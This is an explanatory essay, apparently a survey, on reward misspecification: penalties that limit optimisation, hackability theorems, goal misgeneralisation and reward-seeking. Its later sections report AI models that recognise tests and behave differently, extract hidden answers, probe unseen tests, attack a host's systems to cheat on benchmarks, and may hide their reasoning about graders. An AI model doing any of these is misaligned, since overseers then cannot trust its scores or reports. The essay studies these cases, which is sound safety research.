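Limiting optimisation with a KL penalty can fail if very large errors in the learned reward are common enough. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls quickly with size, and heavy-tailed if it falls slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward despite the penalty, with no more intended reward than the reference policy.

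When large errors are common enough, a policy can have a much higher average error than the reference policy despite a small KL divergence from it. Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so the probability of an error above a million is 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy imitates the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks an answer with an error above a million. Its average error rises by about 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.03. If it instead picks an error above a trillion one time in a million, its average error rises by about a million and its KL divergence is below 0.0001. The intended reward hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With Gaussian errors, however, picking an error of 1,000 standard deviations 0.1% of the time raises the average error by only about one standard deviation,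 and the KL divergence is about 500.

The chi-squared penalty stops both of these heavy-tailed policies. For the first, the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about a million, far more than the policy's gain of 1,000. This protection requires the errors to have finite variance, as does the correlation r.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their theorem implies that, with such errors, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policies reach an arbitrarily high intended reward. They still expect that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, since such distributions are common in the real world. A sample would be poor evidence against heavy tails, because 3,000 draws would almost never include an error with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

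A KL penalty on language models usually compares the probabilities of answers, which is the same as comparing occupancies for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. For agents that act over many steps, the two comparisons can give very different results. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated diabetes patient, where the learned objective rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can guarantee an improvement in general.

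### How the penalties perform

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments where unrestrained optimisation led to reward hacking. In a traffic simulation, for example, the learned objective was average speed and the intended one was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

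| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

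Penalising occupancy helped most in the glucose and tomato environments. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In pandemic control, safety meant giving up most of the possible improvement, even with the chi-squared penalty.

These results are for the best penalty strength of those tried, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it by looking at the intended reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that developers can't do this when they don't know the intended reward. They propose to train the policy against the worst intended reward that has a correlation of r with R̂. In standard deviations, the intended reward in that worst case is

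r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is the average of ẑ under the new policy. The m² corrects for the fact that part of the policy's departure from the reference goes towards higher learned reward, and the correlation fixes how much intended reward that part brings. Only the rest of the departure can be exploited by the worst case. In the million-plan problem at q = 0.1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 1.21 to 1.24 standard deviations.

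In tests on the same five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method, and similar intended rewards. But the worst case depends on r, which Liu and colleagues also didn't know. They tried several values and, for each environment, kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way doesn't establish that the intended reward has that correlation with R̂.

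They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states that the reference policy never did. The penalty for this is infinite in theory, but a neural network estimates the coverage ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and it hadn't trained for long enough. More training reduced these visits. They left runs that included such states out of the worst-case scores and reported the time spent in those states separately. Leaving them out is understandable because the worst case in those states has no limit, but testing the reference policy also provides no information about them.

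### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* limits optimisation by ending training before the intended return can start to fall. The paper treats each policy's occupancies as a point in space. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which its return rises. Training on R̂ roughly follows the steepest path up in R̂'s direction. If R̂ and the intended reward R are less than 90° apart, and training starts inside the solid, the intended return also rises at first. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along that face, and the intended return may fall in the new direction.

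Suppose the developers know that the angle between R and R̂ is at most θ. Any step that points less than 90° − θ away from R̂ is then sure to raise the intended return. The paper proves that the steepest path turns further from R̂ as it goes, so the developers can stop when its angle from R̂ first reaches 90° − θ.

In the million-plan problem, 3,000 uniform draws with no bad plan among them could still miss 1,000 bad plans, which would put R and R̂ about 7° apart. If there are that many, training that follows the steepest path stops with its probability spread over about a quarter of the plans. The chance of a bad plan is then 1.2%, and the average intended reward is 0.82. This is slightly worse than the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but far better than full optimisation, which would earn an intended reward of zero.

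Stopping early also has a drawback when there was no need to stop. The paper's experiments covered small grids, trees and random environments, with many pairs of rewards. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In most of the others, more training would have done no harm, but developers who know only θ can't tell which case they are in. The guarantee also depends on training following the steepest path, which real methods only approximate. A method that jumps straight to a distant policy could pass the stopping point without the developers noticing.

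### Systems that build other systems

Each of these limits applies only to the system that has it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that nothing in particular makes a quantilizer remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose people at the warehouse sometimes write new scheduling programs, so the reference distribution includes a plan to write one. If the quantilizer picks this plan, it may write a program that maximises R̂ without any limit, because such a program is easy to write.

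The bound still holds if the human judgments account for everything the program later does. The chance of a plan with a harmful program is then at most 1/q times its chance under the reference policy. But a judge who reads the plan sees only ordinary office work, and may approve it before the program does anything harmful. The developers would therefore have to test the system's programs as well as its plans, or leave plans that involve writing programs out of the reference distribution and accept that the system can't write software.

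## Can any realistic amount of sampling rule out failure?

Every guarantee so far has needed a condition besides agreement on a sample, such as a short list of known features or a limit on how far the system can move from a reference policy. Some theorists have tried to prove that, without such a condition, no practical amount of checking can rule out failure. Some of them define failure as any change of policy that helps under R̂ and hurts under R, however slightly, while others define it as a result much worse than having no AI system.

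### Almost every pair of objectives can come apart

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists for the learned and intended rewards, the pair is unhackable, and raising the learned return can never lower the intended return.

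Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under R. If R̂ rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under R̂ than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth 1 rather than 2 under R. If R̂ instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms. Any set that scores higher under R̂ includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 under R, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the total under R can't fall.

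This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the kitchen, and another tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The first policy scores higher under R, by 1 to 0.5, and the second scores higher under R̂, by 0.5 to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when random policies are allowed in an environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same return.

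The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, which are its occupancies divided by 1 − γ. Return is a weighted sum of these counts, so all policies with the same return under R lie on a flat surface, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. The same is true of R̂, so a given policy's point lies on one surface for R and one for R̂. Unless the two surfaces coincide, they cross and divide the space around the point into four wedges. Moving into one of these wedges raises return under R̂ and lowers it under R, and moving into the opposite wedge does the reverse.

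A policy that gives every action some probability lies inside the solid that all the policies form, so a small change can take it into any of the wedges. Deterministic policies are only a finite set of points, so the wedges may contain none of them. For any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, some R̂ is unhackable with R but is not equivalent to R and does not give every policy the same return. The theorem still applies to the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because each contains points from which a policy can move in every direction.

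In the million-plan problem, the theorem means that R̂ and R are unhackable only if R̂ is an exact positive rescaling of R, plus a constant, on all million plans (unless one of the two is constant). No sample that leaves out a plan can establish this. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. If R̂ is within 0.001 of R on every plan, the pair is almost certainly hackable, yet a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.002.

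Unhackability doesn't guarantee a small loss either. R̂ rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, so the robot may skip the kitchen and lose a third of the possible reward, even though the deterministic pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts any policy with a low learned return and a high intended return as evidence of hackability, even a complicated policy that a system is unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, probably won't find a policy that solves climate change. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because a system may find them early in training, and developers may then come to trust R̂ before further optimisation makes things worse.

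They suggest that later work should count only differences above a certain size and weight them by how likely training is to reach them. They also cite experiments in which Pan and others hand-wrote imperfect reward functions for several environments. Optimising these functions led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They advise using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before releasing it.

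### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies much larger losses. Designers supply some information about R, and the system builds R̂ from it. Both functions score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. R̂ then stays fixed while the system learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under R̂.

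They define a result as catastrophic if its average intended reward is below a threshold between two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average intended reward a policy can achieve when chosen without any information about R or the environment. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average intended reward from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

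A random policy can do much better than an optimised one because most ways of moving a robot's joints end with the robot on the floor, so a random policy nearly always has a harmless outcome. An optimiser selects a policy by comparing outcomes, regardless of whether a million policies lead to an outcome or only one does.

The theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the system avoids catastrophe, then

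information about R in R̂ ≥ K/p.

K is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the catastrophe threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. K is large when random outcomes are much worse than the threshold.

The proof has four steps:

1. The system picks outcomes as high in R̂'s ranking as its environment allows.
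2. No outcome is available more than a share p of the time, so the system's choices are spread over at least about 1/p outcomes.
3. To keep the average above the threshold, these outcomes have to be much better than random ones.
4. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so R̂ needs separate information about each of them.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest 0, the threshold is 0.5, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. Then K is about 2 bits, so a safe R̂ needs at least 2 million bits of information about R. A yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit. With 3,000 judgments and no other information, the system's average intended reward is at most about 0.026 by the formula.

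This problem differs from that of a bad plan hidden among a million, where every plan is available, so p is 1. Designers who knew the best plan could name it with 20 bits. The bound becomes large only when R̂ has to cover a huge number of possible situations in advance.

Besides judgments, a language model learns from trillions of words, which contain a lot of evidence about what people want. If the model could use that evidence in R̂, a requirement of 2 million bits would be easy to meet. But Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher. In their main example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the entire record of what the agent observes afterwards. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

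### Do real objectives have more structure?

The assumption of independent rewards is the obvious weakness. It means that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in the colour of a parcel. It therefore rules out the shared features that made a three-question test possible earlier.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

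They argue that p may still be tiny. Their argument assumes that each policy leads to one definite outcome, and that in any given environment the system can bring about either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. The second assumption seems wrong for broad groups. On a given day, the warehouse robot can nearly always bring about some sequence of events in which every parcel arrives and nobody gets hurt, but it almost certainly can't bring about one exact sequence, timed to the millisecond. If all these sequences had the same reward, and the robot could achieve at least one of them in 90% of environments, 1/p would be only about 1.1. With K still at about 2 bits, the bound would be just over 2 bits.

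Grouping outcomes reduces the number of judgments needed only if somebody already knows the right groups, because all the outcomes in a group have to be equally good. If designers put every successful delivery into one group, it will include deliveries that leave the fire door blocked. Dividing the group correctly requires knowing that fire doors matter, and the theorem assumes that the system knows this before the designers supply any information.

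The result also doesn't cover a system that keeps learning about R. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could correct the system as they watch it act, that the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or that it could learn what people want from the environment itself. With any of these methods, the designers wouldn't have to cover every situation in advance, but Marklund and colleagues don't establish when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

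### Less optimisation, some benefit

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that a system with a very poor R̂ can still be useful if it doesn't optimise too hard. The system starts from a random choice among the policies that achieve the contemporary value, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that choice. For any amount of information above zero, there is some R̂ and some penalty strength with which the system does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

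When the penalty is strong, loosening it slightly changes the average intended return in proportion to the covariance between the learned and intended returns across the starting policies. Optimising R̂ therefore raises the average intended return at first, even if R̂ is only weakly correlated with R.

The paper's introduction says that the right amount of constraint "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny. It also gives no method for finding the right penalty. Because the KL penalty becomes infinite for any policy outside the starting set, the system can only choose among policies that already looked best to someone with no information, and it can't improve at all if there is only one such policy.

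### How long it takes to reach agreement

People and AI systems could also try to resolve their differences by communicating. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how long this would take, and a revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), gives lower and upper limits on that time.

The setup has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected values for each objective differ by at most a tolerance τ. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of the work, calls this setup extremely general because it doesn't assume neural networks or a particular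 reward-learning method.

In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/τ).

If we ignore the constant factor and use a tolerance of 0.01, one person and one AI system with a single objective need about 27 bits. 100 agents with 1,000 objectives need about 66 million bits. Nayebi concludes that people should first agree on a short list of values for AI systems to have.

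This formula does not depend on the number of states, S. That number matters only for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first establish common beliefs through a particular set of equations, and no single bit can change the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor. For these methods, the log(1/τ) in the formula becomes Sν + log(1/τ), where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With two agents, one objective, a million states and a ν of 0.5, this gives about 2 million bits.

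Nayebi also describes a method that always reaches agreement. As long as two agents disagree, passing messages around the group will soon give some agent a message it didn't expect, which lets it rule out some states. After enough messages, the agents' beliefs are consistent with a common starting point. From then on, their expectations move like an unbiased random walk between 0 and 1, which can't keep taking large steps forever. The number of messages is at most proportional to MN²S plus a term that doesn't depend on the number of states, so agreement is possible but slow in a large state space.

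These results apply only indirectly to R and R̂. All the agents use the same function for each objective and disagree about which state they are in. To represent a disagreement about values, the state would have to include what people want. The agents also compare only their expected values. A person's ratings and a reward model's scores might both average 0.45 across all plans while differing on every individual plan. We could make them agree on each of a million plans by treating every plan as a separate objective, but the formula then gives about 27 million bits, which is no improvement on having a person rate every plan.

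Even for two agents with limited computing power, one objective and a tolerance of 0.5, the paper's bound on the number of computations has about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper limit for one method, in which the agents also have to pass for perfect reasoners, so it doesn't rule out a faster method.

### Qualities that nobody measures

Another argument comes from economics. Marklund and colleagues compare designing a reward function to the problem of an employer who can't fully observe a worker. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus.

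The same thing can happen to the warehouse robot without any rare state or hidden bad plan. Suppose it divides its effort between speed and care, with the two shares adding up to 1. The intended reward is √speed + √care, which is highest when the shares are equal. R̂ gives full weight to √speed but multiplies √care by a weight w, because testers measure care less thoroughly. The robot settles on the division that maximises R̂.

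| Weight on care (w) | Effort spent on care | Intended reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.09 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 1.41 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 0% |

The robot puts too little effort into care whenever w is below 1, so in this sense the failure is inevitable. But the loss shrinks much faster than the error in the weight. At w = 0.9, the loss is only about a thousandth of the reward, because small departures from the best division barely reduce the reward.

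Much larger losses are possible if care is essential. If the intended reward is ln(speed) + ln(care), for example, it falls without limit as care approaches zero. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that leaving relevant features out of R̂ can make the intended reward arbitrarily low. They note that the result covers only environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. The argument also holds only if the qualities trade off against each other. If careful robots dropped fewer parcels and so finished sooner, rewarding speed would encourage care as well.

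If testers can inspect only a tenth of deliveries for care during training, they can choose these at random and count each result ten times. The average weight on care is then 1, and the robot has the right incentive, provided that it can't tell which deliveries they will inspect. A limited number of checks is therefore enough for a quality that the testers have thought of. More checks don't help with a quality that nobody has thought of, because the testers will give it no weight.

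### When the worst case is hard to find

An error in R̂ causes loss only if the system finds it, which may be as hard for the system as for the testers. If one plan in a million is bad, best-of-n with n = 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of drawing a bad plan, the same as testers who make 3,000 random draws. A system that searches no harder than the testers is therefore unlikely to fail on any one request, but over a million requests it would still choose a bad plan about 3,000 times.

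Some errors in R̂ may be impossible for any real system to exploit. Suppose R̂ overrates every plan that contains the prime factors of a certain 600-digit number, and that no known method can find those factors in a reasonable time. A perfect optimiser would incur a large regret from this error, but no real system would.

Assuming that most errors are like this would be risky, since a local search can sometimes reach an error much sooner than random draws would. The system may also have information that the testers lack. For instance, a system in use next year will routinely receive requests containing that year's news, which today's testers can't write. An error that is too hard for one system to find may also be easy for a more capable one using the same R̂.

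### Estimating behaviour from a model's weights

Sampling uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Developers of a neural network also have its weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates each output, and examining these may reveal a rare failure that no sample contains.

For example, suppose a network gives a harmful answer only when 20 independent switches are all on, and each switch is on half the time. This happens about once in a million inputs, so a test on 3,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss the harmful answer. Someone who could see the switches in the weights could calculate its probability as (½)²⁰ without running the network.

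The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to develop methods of this kind for real networks. In 2024, its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published experiments estimating how often small language models would rank a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. The models had one, two or four layers, which is tiny compared with those in commercial use, and the true probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. One approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated it to rare cases. Another searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected for the search with importance weights. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling with the same number of runs. The search was the most accurate, so the best method still relied on samples, though much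 better chosen ones.

The calculation is harder for larger networks because their parts are rarely independent. If the 20 switches always turned on together, the harmful answer would appear half the time, and multiplying the separate probabilities would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 500,000.

Even a perfect estimate would need an exact definition of the event and the inputs. A particular next word is easy to define, but harm under R is not, because R exists only in people's judgments. Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful outputs and estimate how often it would flag one. They would then need to check whether that network agrees with people on the outputs that matter, including any that nobody has yet seen.

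## Does the argument apply to trained agents that may not maximise a learned objective?

The bounds so far apply to a system that searches for high values of R̂, even if it stops early or stays near a reference policy. Many trained agents don't contain R̂. Developers use it to train a neural network, which then acts without it. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward probably won't be the main goal of such an agent. If he is right, asking what would maximise R̂ is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

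### Reward as a training signal

Turner's essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of these, the system tries an action, and training then changes each weight in the network by

(step size) × (return that followed) × (effect of the weight on the log-probability of the action).

In the policy-gradient formula, the return only scales the update to the network. Actions that preceded a high reward become more likely in similar situations, but the formula does not give the network a desire for reward.

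In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI system when it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the responses that connect the two. If the system later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. Pressing it would train the system to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, and a system whose goal is clean floors would avoid that.

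Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't aim for it.

Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for it. Some algorithms also provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

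### What remains of the regret bound

A trained agent may not follow the policy with the highest return under R̂. As with best-of-n, its regret bound therefore has to include the amount by which the best policy's return under R̂ exceeds that of the chosen policy:

regret ≤ [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + (C* + Ĉ) × ε/(1 − γ)

Turner's argument gives a reason to expect a smaller coverage ratio Ĉ. A warehouse robot that has learned to deliver parcels may keep delivering them, even though blocking the fire door would score higher under R̂. It then visits mostly the same states as in the old logs, so R̂'s error at the door does little harm.

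If R̂ equals R everywhere, ε is zero and a perfect optimiser has no regret. However, a trained agent can still have large regret from the first term, because its learned behaviour may earn little reward under either function in unfamiliar situations.

### Looking for a grader's mistakes

Turner also objects to designs in which an agent's goal is a high rating. Suppose a robot looks for the plan that a model of its manager would rate highest. Any plan that the model overrates can then serve the robot's goal, and a thorough search will find the model's largest errors. A robot that wants to deliver parcels also has to evaluate plans, but it has no reason to look for plans that it would mistakenly rate highly.

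People usually choose by comparing a few options. Someone who compares three plans for the day may overrate one, but rarely by much. If 1,000 of a million possible plans are bad, a system that draws three at random and keeps the one it rates highest has only a 0.3% chance of picking a bad one.

This is a good argument against building agents that search for high ratings, but wanting the right outcome doesn't make an agent's estimates accurate. If the parcel robot compares a million plans, it is still likely to overrate the one with the highest estimate. However, unlike a robot that only wants the rating, it has a reason to double-check a plan that looks surprisingly good.

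### Selection can do the searching

An agent that doesn't search for errors in R̂ may still exploit them if a search produced the agent. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore tend to favour the first approach.

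Lukas Finnveden added that this is more plausible if reward always differs slightly from the intended task. A system trained on human ratings can then nearly always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not determine what the system learns, because training has other biases, such as regularisation, which discourages some solutions regardless of their reward. Byrnes also pointed out that a capable agent may avoid experiences that would change its goals.

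The outcome depends partly on the amount of selection. Suppose one plan in a million is bad, the intended rewards of the others are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and a policy starts by choosing uniformly among all the plans. Each round of idealised training multiplies every plan's probability by e to the power of its learned reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Rounds | Chance of the bad plan | Average intended reward |
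|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The policy never compares plans or calculates R̂. After 50 rounds it performs well and almost always avoids the bad plan, but further training makes it choose that plan nearly every time.

Real training is less thorough, because it can only reinforce what the policy has tried. The starting policy would almost certainly miss the bad plan in 3,000 attempts. But neural networks generalise from one plan to similar ones, so training can move a policy towards a bad plan that it rarely or never tried at first.

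Selection can also happen after training. Suppose developers train 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of learning to exploit an error in R̂, and that agents that exploit it outscore all the others. If the developers keep the top scorer, there is a 63% chance that it exploits the error. Turner's argument is therefore most reassuring when both the agent and its developers make little use of R̂ to choose between options.

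### The same behaviour from a different goal

If reward isn't the agent's goal, testers can ignore R̂ and check the finished agent's behaviour directly, by putting it in situations drawn from a test distribution and judging what it does. By the rule of three, if the agent doesn't fail in any of 3,000 draws, its failure rate under that distribution is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

Testers check the finished policy, so further optimisation can't move it away from what they tested, but the environment can change. If every situation is at most ten times as likely in use as in the test, the limit rises to 1%. If use includes situations absent from the test, there is no limit, because the agent may have a goal that matches the intended one only in the tested situations.

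*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and others with an agent that played a simple video game. The agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was at the end of the level during training. It learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. So when the coin was somewhere else, the agent could still play the game competently but pursued the wrong goal.

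Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward had no error, so R̂ equalled R and ε was zero. More training levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because both goals led to the same actions in all of them. Levels with the coin elsewhere would have separated the two goals, but the designers would have had to anticipate the need for them.

Including only a few levels where the coin is not at the end may not be enough. Suppose one level in 1,000 is like this, and an agent that heads for the end loses a full point on those levels and nothing on the others. Its average loss is 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average loss can leave the wrong goal in place. Its worst loss on any level is 1, so training that minimises the worst loss would rule out this agent.

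*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments with small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were also more robust than ordinary training on random environments, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. This protection can't cover environments that the designers leave out.

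Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn when several goals fit their training. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a different object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of objects made from four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that the agents had never seen.

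Training an agent to reach red crosses does not specify whether it should prefer a black cross or a red diamond. Yet the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

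The experiment used toy mazes, and the same patterns may not hold for language models. But it shows that an agent can have stable preferences about situations its training never covered, and that two agents with the same current task can have different preferences because of their earlier training. An agent's training history can therefore provide information that a sample of its current behaviour doesn't.

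### When a system recognises a test

Predicting a system's behaviour in use from tests also assumes that it behaves the same way in both. It may behave differently if it can tell them apart, for instance because test requests are unusually tidy.

How much this matters depends on how many tests the system recognises, and which ones. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random fifth of 3,000 tests, only about 2,400 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If it recognises a random 99%, only about 30 are informative and the limit is about 10%. If it recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, it can pass all 3,000 however often it misbehaves in use.

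In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that such recognition increased during an experimental training run. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) discuss the run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and came before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run didn't train the model on alignment tests.

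The figures count only what the model wrote down, so it may have recognised other tests without mentioning them. In one of the tests, later safety training greatly reduced both misbehaviour and written reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

The same ambiguity affects a newer model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to tell Apollo's testers that it was in a test. It may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

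### High scores without the intended work

Evidence from 2026 shows that capable agents exploit errors in how tests score them. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

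| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, but the first and last rows show how far a learned objective and an intended one can diverge on the same behaviour. A grader that missed all the cheating would record the last figure, which is more than 20 times the first.

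Rogero (2026) collects further cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In one case, the software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

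Rogero concludes that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, but finds mixed evidence on whether they use exploits more often. In two of the three comparisons of frequency he describes, more capable models cheated more, with exceptions for one developer's models in each. In the third, they cheated less.

These cases show that some trained agents do look for a grader's mistakes, but they don't show what an agent's goal is. An agent may exploit a test because it wants a high score, because training reinforced a particular trick, or because it interprets the task as a puzzle in which any method is allowed. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, and that it set out to measure Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment.

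METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR also says that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the number of failures found could therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and a fall in how often a model mentions tests is ambiguous in the same way.

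### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to investigate an agent's goal is to change its beliefs about what is rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using models saved at several points during the training of o3, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one that follows their intentions.

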